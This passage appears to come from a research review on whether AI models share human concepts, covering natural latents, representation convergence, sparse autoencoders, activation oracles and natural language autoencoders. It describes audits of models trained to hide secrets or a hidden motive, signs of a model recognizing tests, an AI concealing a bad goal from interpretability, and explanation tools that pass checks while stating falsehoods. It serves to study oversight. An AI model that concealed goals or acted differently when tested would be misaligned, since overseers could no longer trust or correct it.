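Wentworth and David Lorell later addressed part of this in *Natural Latents* (2025), with a theorem that also works for finite systems and approximate concepts. They start from a difficulty they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions but have completely different contents. They ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that a latent variable in her model is a function of the latent variables in another agent Bob's model, without knowing what Bob's variables are.

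Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

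A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. An observer can estimate it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both of their latents mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

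For the "if" part, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match, because both equal Alice's latent, and two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. The value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. This trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's guarantee requires her latent to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and therefore satisfies redundancy.

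### Two thousand coin flips

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell's coin example shows why. The coin's bias Λ, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 1,000 flips each.

The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch by looking at the first. But it is not perfectly redundant, since neither batch is enough to determine it exactly. With a fair coin, the share of heads in 1,000 flips typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, so one batch might contain 490 heads and the other 513. This typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of flips n grows, but it never reaches zero.

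To get a number, Wentworth and Lorell replace the bias with a coarser quantity, the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines this median exactly, while the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A coin with a bias of 0.9 will give a majority of heads in both batches, and across all possible coins the two medians disagree only about 2 percent of the time.

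A more general form of the theorem covers such cases. If one latent mediates to within ε₁ bits and another is redundant to within ε₂ bits, the first determines the second to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If Bob thinks in terms of exact biases and Alice only in terms of whether a coin favors heads or tails, her concept can be expressed in his terms with very little loss.

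The reverse translation fails because the median does not mediate. Batches with 510 and 990 heads have the same median but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth is a compromise, with the two batches suggesting different values for about 14 percent of coins. Finer rounding would make them disagree more often, and coarser rounding would leave more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

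The size of the batches also matters. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so an agent that treated every flip as a separate part of the world would find almost no redundancy. The theorem is useful only if Alice and Bob first agree on a sensible division, so the reviewers' point about variables applies here too.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

This is progress on de Blanc's problem. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory fully explains the connection between them, then the old theory's natural latents over those parts carry over to the new theory. If a machine has a goal about the temperature of a room, its quantum model should therefore contain something corresponding to temperature.

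But the guarantee covers only matters on which the two agents make the same predictions. In the vault example, an AI that expects a thief to fake the video will disagree with a person who doesn't about what a second, hidden camera would show. Alice and Bob can still use the theorem where they agree, but people most want a translation when the AI knows something they don't.

The theorem also proves that a function exists but does not give a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. The objection about codes also applies here. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent.

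Goals can depend on concepts that do not meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose Alice cares whether the coin is exactly fair. Bob may use the record of the first 1,000 flips as his latent, and his predictions will be just as good as hers, but that record does not establish whether the coin is exactly fair. Demski's example of depression has a similar problem. If the symptoms reinforce one another directly, no single hidden condition makes them independent, so mediation fails and the theorem does not guarantee that an AI's model contains anything matching "depression".

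### Whether AI models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence about trained models. It proposes that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

A network turns each input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The numbers in two networks are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. For each input, they found the k nearest neighbors in both networks and calculated the share in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its sets of neighbors matched those of the vision models.

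The match was still far from complete, with a score of only 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, about 1.6 of each picture's ten neighbors were shared, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks favor simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world of separate events, in which every kind of sensor records each event in its own unique way. A network that learns to tell which observations occur close together in time will come to measure similarity by

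PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

up to a constant. If two events each occur in 10 percent of time windows and occur together in 5 percent, this is log 5, or about 1.6, whether the network sees photographs or reads reports. Real photographs and captions do not correspond so neatly. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", as one reviewer of the paper pointed out. More detailed captions did bring the language and vision models closer together.

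*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory to a training method used in practice, in which a network learns from pairs of inputs treated as views of the same thing. Separately trained networks provably learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data come from the same world and their pairs link the same states of that world. If one team paired whales with fish and another paired them with cows, the theorem would give no reason to expect their networks' representations to match.

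### Translating without a dictionary

A stronger test is to translate between two models' embeddings without examples of which ones correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a million text embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, and trained a pair of translators through a shared middle space. The training rewarded translations that resembled real embeddings, matched the original when translated back, and preserved the distances between texts. The work grew out of research on translating words between languages, but it resembles de Blanc's pair of maps, which also relied on structure alone.

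A translation passed the test if it was closer to the right text's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Some of the models shared an underlying design, and their embeddings nearly matched without translation. Pairs with different designs were a better test, because their untranslated embeddings almost never passed.

| Test | Correct matches between models of different designs |
| --- | --- |
| New texts like those used in training | 82% to 100% |
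| Medical records | 1% to 60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text | 0% to 72% |

The top row is impressive evidence that these models share a lot of structure, but the method is fragile. Many training runs were unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several. For one pair of models, 81 percent of matches were correct with 50,000 embeddings from one side, but only 1 percent were correct with 10,000. Medical records are also closer to an ontological crisis, where a translation has to work on things unlike those it came from.

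### How much of the similarity is real

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, with a fixed number of inputs, some common similarity measures rise as embeddings get longer, even between unrelated data. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match, which for two networks with 30 layers each means picking the highest of 900 scores, any of which could be high by chance.

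Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs, so that pictures go with the wrong captions, and repeat the whole calculation many times. A score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero, τ. A measure with a maximum of 1 then gives the corrected score

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

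The agreement about neighbors may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to millions. The share of nearest neighbors common to vision and language models fell, while the share for pairs of models of the same kind remained stable. Agreement between vision and language models held up only when the neighborhood grew with the collection, to one percent of all items. In a small collection, the neighbors of a dog picture might be any other dogs, but in a huge one they would have to be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and a caption may not mention either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since a fixed number of neighbors lies closer to each item as the collection grows. Both papers could be right, and a goal that depends on a fine distinction would need the close agreement that the tests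 have not found.

Training alone does not always produce convergence. The 2023 reviewers cited small networks that learned different representations of the same mathematical operations, even though they had the same design and were trained on the same data in the same order. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still do not agree on what the models would converge to.

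*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a deeper, philosophical objection. It argues that measures of similarity cannot settle what a representation is about, because of the disjunction problem. Suppose that part of a network responds to both cod and whales. That part could represent fish and sometimes make mistakes, or it could represent "fish or whale" and be correct every time. The machine in the bay had the same ambiguity in its old concept of fish, and two networks that shared that concept would match perfectly under either reading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the inference that they converge on one underlying reality. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to one.

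### AI models and people

Agreement between two AI models is only indirect evidence about people, since both might differ from people in the same way. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which network activity resembles brain activity, and others in which networks' measures of similarity between images match people's judgments. They also reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text arrange colors much as human vision does. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets up a more demanding test by examining whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge also bring them closer to human brains.

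Wentworth and Lorell also argue that because babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, they must already have narrowed down what it could mean before hearing it. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that other kinds of minds would share them, because babies have similar brains as well as similar surroundings.

Most of the AI models in these tests learned from text or labels that people had written. Training strongly rewards a network that predicts English captions for learning English speakers' concepts, whether or not those concepts are natural. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning. The source of the agreement may not matter much for aligning present-day models, but it matters more for an AI that has learned largely from its own experiments, the kind that alignment researchers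 expect to have the strangest ontologies.

Such an AI might also have natural concepts that people have not reached yet. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that people today may lack an equally basic concept. If the universality hypothesis is true, people could eventually learn that concept, but the AI might act on it first.

### Shared concepts and shared values

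None of these measures concerns what a mind wants. Like the alien in the argument over the pointers problem, an AI could share people's concept of happiness without caring whether people are happy. Wentworth made a similar point about what his own research could achieve. If researchers could specify a strawberry on a plate exactly as people mean it, an AI with that goal would produce a real strawberry but might take over the world to do so.

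The reviewers describe a more fortunate possibility, that human values are a natural abstraction. Capable AIs would then represent them in a simple form, and designers would only have to direct the AI at that part of its model. It seems more likely that only some of the things people value are natural concepts. Warmth is a good candidate, but McCluskey's rule about people who exist "now" is a poor one. People who share the same concepts can also still disagree about what they want. The people of the fishing village could all learn exactly the AI's concept of a whale and still vote differently on whether a bay full of whales is what they wanted.

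## Interpretability: looking for human concepts inside trained models

If an AI's model of the world already contains something close to the human concept of happiness, its designers could find that concept inside the trained network and make it the AI's goal, without having to define happiness themselves. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the name "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal relies on interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. Interpretability researchers can examine real networks, whereas MIRI had asked how a programmer could find the concept of diamonds in a model that did not exist yet.

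### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's strategy has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target, such as human values or what the user intends.
2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that search so that it aims at the concept.

This would remove a standard worry in alignment, that training might give an AI a different goal from the one its trainers meant to reward. The designers would still have to choose a good target.

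The first step assumes that the model contains the concept, which is a form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth thought designers would more likely have to write the target in terms of the AI's own concepts than find human values ready-made. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express that way than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that the AI's concept corresponding to what people care about might be very fuzzy. That would matter most in an AI that searches hard for the best plan, as the diamond maximizer would.

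The second step assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process that can accept any goal. One commenter thought this unlikely because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10^15 calculations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, but then generating those ten would be most of the task, and retargeting might not affect how the model generates them. Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for judging whether a move is likely to win. If Stockfish were given the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible, the search could still run, but the rules of thumb would be useless.

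Wentworth replied that an AI can generate new rules of thumb for new goals. For example, a program can roughly estimate its distance from the exit of a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, and the same method works for any other destination. He also argued that something in a human mind must accept new goals, since one colleague had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and moderated online debates. The first commenter came to find this design plausible, but still expected trained systems to be more specialized and was unsure where "concepts" would be located in it. The uncertainty about concepts seems the most serious doubt, because the first and third steps both depend on where they are.

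The strategy also needs very good interpretability tools. The same commenter pointed out that other safety schemes can use weak ones. If two AIs debate in front of a judge, for instance, evidence that one is thinking about pathogens is useful even if nobody can locate its goal. An AI with a bad goal might also try to hide it, so another participant suggested running the tools from the start of training.

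Even a successful edit might not last. Wentworth warned that the AI would have to handle "ontology shifts" well, or the target might fall apart, and he expected designers to repeat the retargeting as training went on. Repeating the edit helps only if they can recognize the concept each time, which is the difficulty Arbital had described for an AI that reorganizes its model. Wentworth's proposal has a documented link with the older debate. A comment in Jenner's 2022 discussion of ontology identification cites his post, and *The Pointer Resolution Problem* quotes and criticizes his three steps.

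### Sparse autoencoders

To find one concept in a network, it would help to have a list of them all. The raw material is the network's activations, which are hard to read because a single number usually helps to represent many different things. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. A common version works as follows:

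1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. Each activation x is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.
2. An encoder converts x into a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them below zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant.
4. Training adjusts both parts to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between them.
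5. A person or another AI gives each feature a name.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to name a feature. Researchers can read the passages that activate it most strongly, look for the words whose representations are closest to its direction, or ask a language model to describe it. The resulting name is a human interpretation of a direction that comes from the network.

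An invented example shows how the list can depend on the settings. Suppose a network represents "has fins" and "is a mammal" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a whale as their sum. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction can rebuild the whale exactly, using both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger autoencoder has room for a "whale" feature that points midway between the two. Using that feature alone at strength √2 also rebuilds the whale exactly but lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ, so training favors the "whale" feature.

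The "has fins" feature then stays at zero for whales, because the whale feature already includes the fins. A researcher who reads the passages that activate it will find cod, herring and tuna, and may well name it "fish". In the smaller autoencoder, the same feature covered whales too. A goal attached to this feature would therefore value whales under the smaller autoencoder but not under the larger one, even though the network is the same. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger autoencoder divides a broad feature into narrower ones, and feature absorption when a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases.

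In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models form a unique and complete list of basic units. They compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that the smaller ones were incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, and found that the large one's features often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. So the features are not basic units either. They suggest choosing whatever size suits the task.

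The features an autoencoder learns depend on more than its size. Training starts from random numbers, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". The training text matters too. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model on invented documents to give it a hidden motive. An autoencoder helped investigators find the motive only when its own training text included those documents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that a single named feature can cover several meanings, and that features can duplicate one another.

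All this variation comes from the method, since the network stays the same. The experiments do not show whether the network has one definite set of concepts that sparse autoencoders fail to recover, or whether there are many equally good ways to divide up what it represents. Either way, researchers cannot currently treat a sparse autoencoder's output as the model's ontology. This may be harmless for clear cases such as cod, since any reasonable list of features will probably include one that responds to it. But for a case like the whale, a researcher who sets λ or the number of features may be settling a question of value without knowing it.

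### Concepts that people lack

A search for human concepts will miss any concept that humans do not have. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself without human examples, is a good place to look for such concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

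The sample was only four people, but each had won a world championship title of some kind, so they were probably not just catching up on chess theory that others already knew. Schut and colleagues also selected for learnable concepts, so the experiment shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but not how many they can't. In chess, a good concept also leads to better moves. If an AI had an unfamiliar concept of a person or of suffering, people would have no such measure for deciding whether to adopt it.

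Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that even a concept the two seem to share will differ on close inspection. They therefore recommend inventing words, some to name machine concepts for people to learn and others to convey human concepts precisely to machines. For example, researchers had given the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the machine's concept "sentiment_M", to remind people that it is probably not quite what they mean by sentiment.

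They also tested the idea by training a language model to understand a new word for response length and another for diversity. The training used data about which responses people preferred and left the rest of the model unchanged. Prompts containing these words produced responses of the intended kind. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good response, and the responses it produced helped them see what that notion was. The first two words conveyed human concepts to the model, which is easier than the reverse because people could judge whether the result was right.

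One reply is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but argue that the descriptions would be cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time you mention one. On their own account, then, the existing vocabulary would be inconvenient rather than inadequate, so the claim in their title looks too strong. Still, the inconvenience is real, and chess players would get much less done without words like "fork" and "pin".

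Another reply is that the gap will close as models improve, and evidence that models converge supports this to some extent. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once machines surpass people, as AlphaZero has in chess. They also admit that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it. The people of the fishing village could accurately label the AI's concept "fish_M", but they would still have to learn which animals it covers and decide whether they care about those animals.

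### Secrets and activation oracles

Most recent tools take the opposite approach and describe activations in ordinary English. Researchers often test these tools on models whose secrets they already know, so that they can check the answers. Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of language model to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A separate language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

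Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor, as did the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into the words the model would predict from it. But the most effective method was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, without examining the model's internals. The secrets were ordinary words and facts, so the test measured how well each method drew out information the model was withholding. It did not involve any difference between the model's concepts and the auditor's.

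In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher writes a prompt containing placeholders and a question, such as what the secret word is, then adds the other model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. The oracles had learned from about a million examples of simpler tasks, such as classifying a text or predicting the words next to it. On the models with a secret word, the oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On the coded instructions, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52.

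An oracle can succeed without reporting anything about the model's concepts. As *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, it might reconstruct the original text from the activation and then answer as any reader of that text would. An oracle that does this is much like the human simulator that ARC worried about. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, another model could get everything in the descriptions from the text alone. The secret-word test is better in this respect because the word never appears in the text.

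### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest an answer. Anthropic's paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that uses no questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is English text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description of a few paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of h from the description alone. Training rewards both for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

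This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Before the main training, the researchers therefore ask Claude to guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and train both copies on these guesses. After the main training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

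The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead.

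The rhyme experiment is the better evidence that a description can capture a concept the model uses, because changing the description changed what the model did. The experiment only partly succeeded, since some of the new rhymes made little sense.

Anthropic also uses the method to look for things a model represents but does not mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized a test on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, as it should if the descriptions track something real. In the hidden-motive experiment, an auditor that had not seen the invented documents found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it.

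These researchers mostly place themselves in a different tradition from the writers on ontological crises. In their discussions of related work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cover the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, and Cywiński and colleagues cover audits of models deliberately trained to misbehave. Neither discussion mentions de Blanc, the pointers problem or ARC's report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one of their results as eliciting "latent knowledge", but sharing a phrase with ARC's report is weak evidence of influence. Hewitt and colleagues are slightly closer to the ontological crisis literature because they cite Burns's work on truth probes.

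### Descriptions that work but are false

The descriptions contain many errors. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the original text or had no support in it. In one case the text gave a singer's real name, and the description gave three wrong names instead. Yet a reader who saw only the description could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

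A false description can be useful because the reconstructor learns its own way of mapping descriptions to activations, which doesn't depend on the descriptions being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by starting with deliberately false guesses from Claude. The resulting autoencoder's reconstructions accounted for 68 percent of the variation in activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Training also reduced the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21 percent to 7.6 percent.

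Training removed some of what the head start introduced. When the experimenters had Claude end every guess with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence was gone within 100 rounds, because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. So training discards text that doesn't help reconstruction but keeps false claims that do. The experiment used a small model and less data than Anthropic had. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, but only 24 percent of claims about its details were. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for their themes.

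Lek and colleagues also found a gap in what the reward can measure. If activations have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach from a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. These average to zero, so with no description the error is 2. The description "north or east" rules out two of the four and cuts the error to about 0.59. The description "north or south" also rules out two, but north and south cancel out, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues proposed a reward that takes account of the whole range of activations that fit a description. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

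Šekrst and Geld (2026) state the underlying objection generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Rebuilding an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much false claims affect identification and reconstruction. Descriptions identified the right activation from 40 candidates 95.0 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent when one claim was falsified. Falsifying a claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation increased it by nearly 24. If the machine in the bay had such a tool, a description with "fish" where it should have "whale" might score almost as well as the correct one.

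### Checking descriptions against behavior

Some information in the descriptions does seem to come from the model being described. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a small language model predict an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. The model nearly always did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. This is hard to explain if the descriptions only restate the text, and it suggests that the model represents facts it cannot report when asked directly. Training the autoencoder for longer did not reliably help. For example, descriptions became less informative about a book's period even as the reconstructions improved.

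The tools have done worse at explaining why models behave as they do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behavior from ordinary use and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had misled it. The researchers then had an AI predict which edits would change a model's behavior. This predictor was no more accurate with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

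The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behavior, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that made a difference. Retargeting a search requires this causal knowledge, because many concepts will be active at the same time and designers have to know which one guides the AI's choices. The earlier successes came mostly from models that researchers had trained to hide something, which may be an easier problem.

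These tests only asked for things that people already had words for, such as a secret word, a native language or a hidden motive, so they could not show how a verbalizer handles a concept that no human shares. A verbalizer has to produce English whatever the activation represents, just as de Blanc's map had to match every new state with some mixture of old ones. If an AI had such a concept, the tool would probably describe it with the nearest familiar words, and a reader would have no warning that the fit was poor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible to put into words. AlphaZero's concepts might make a good test, since someone could check whether an English description helped a grandmaster find the right move.
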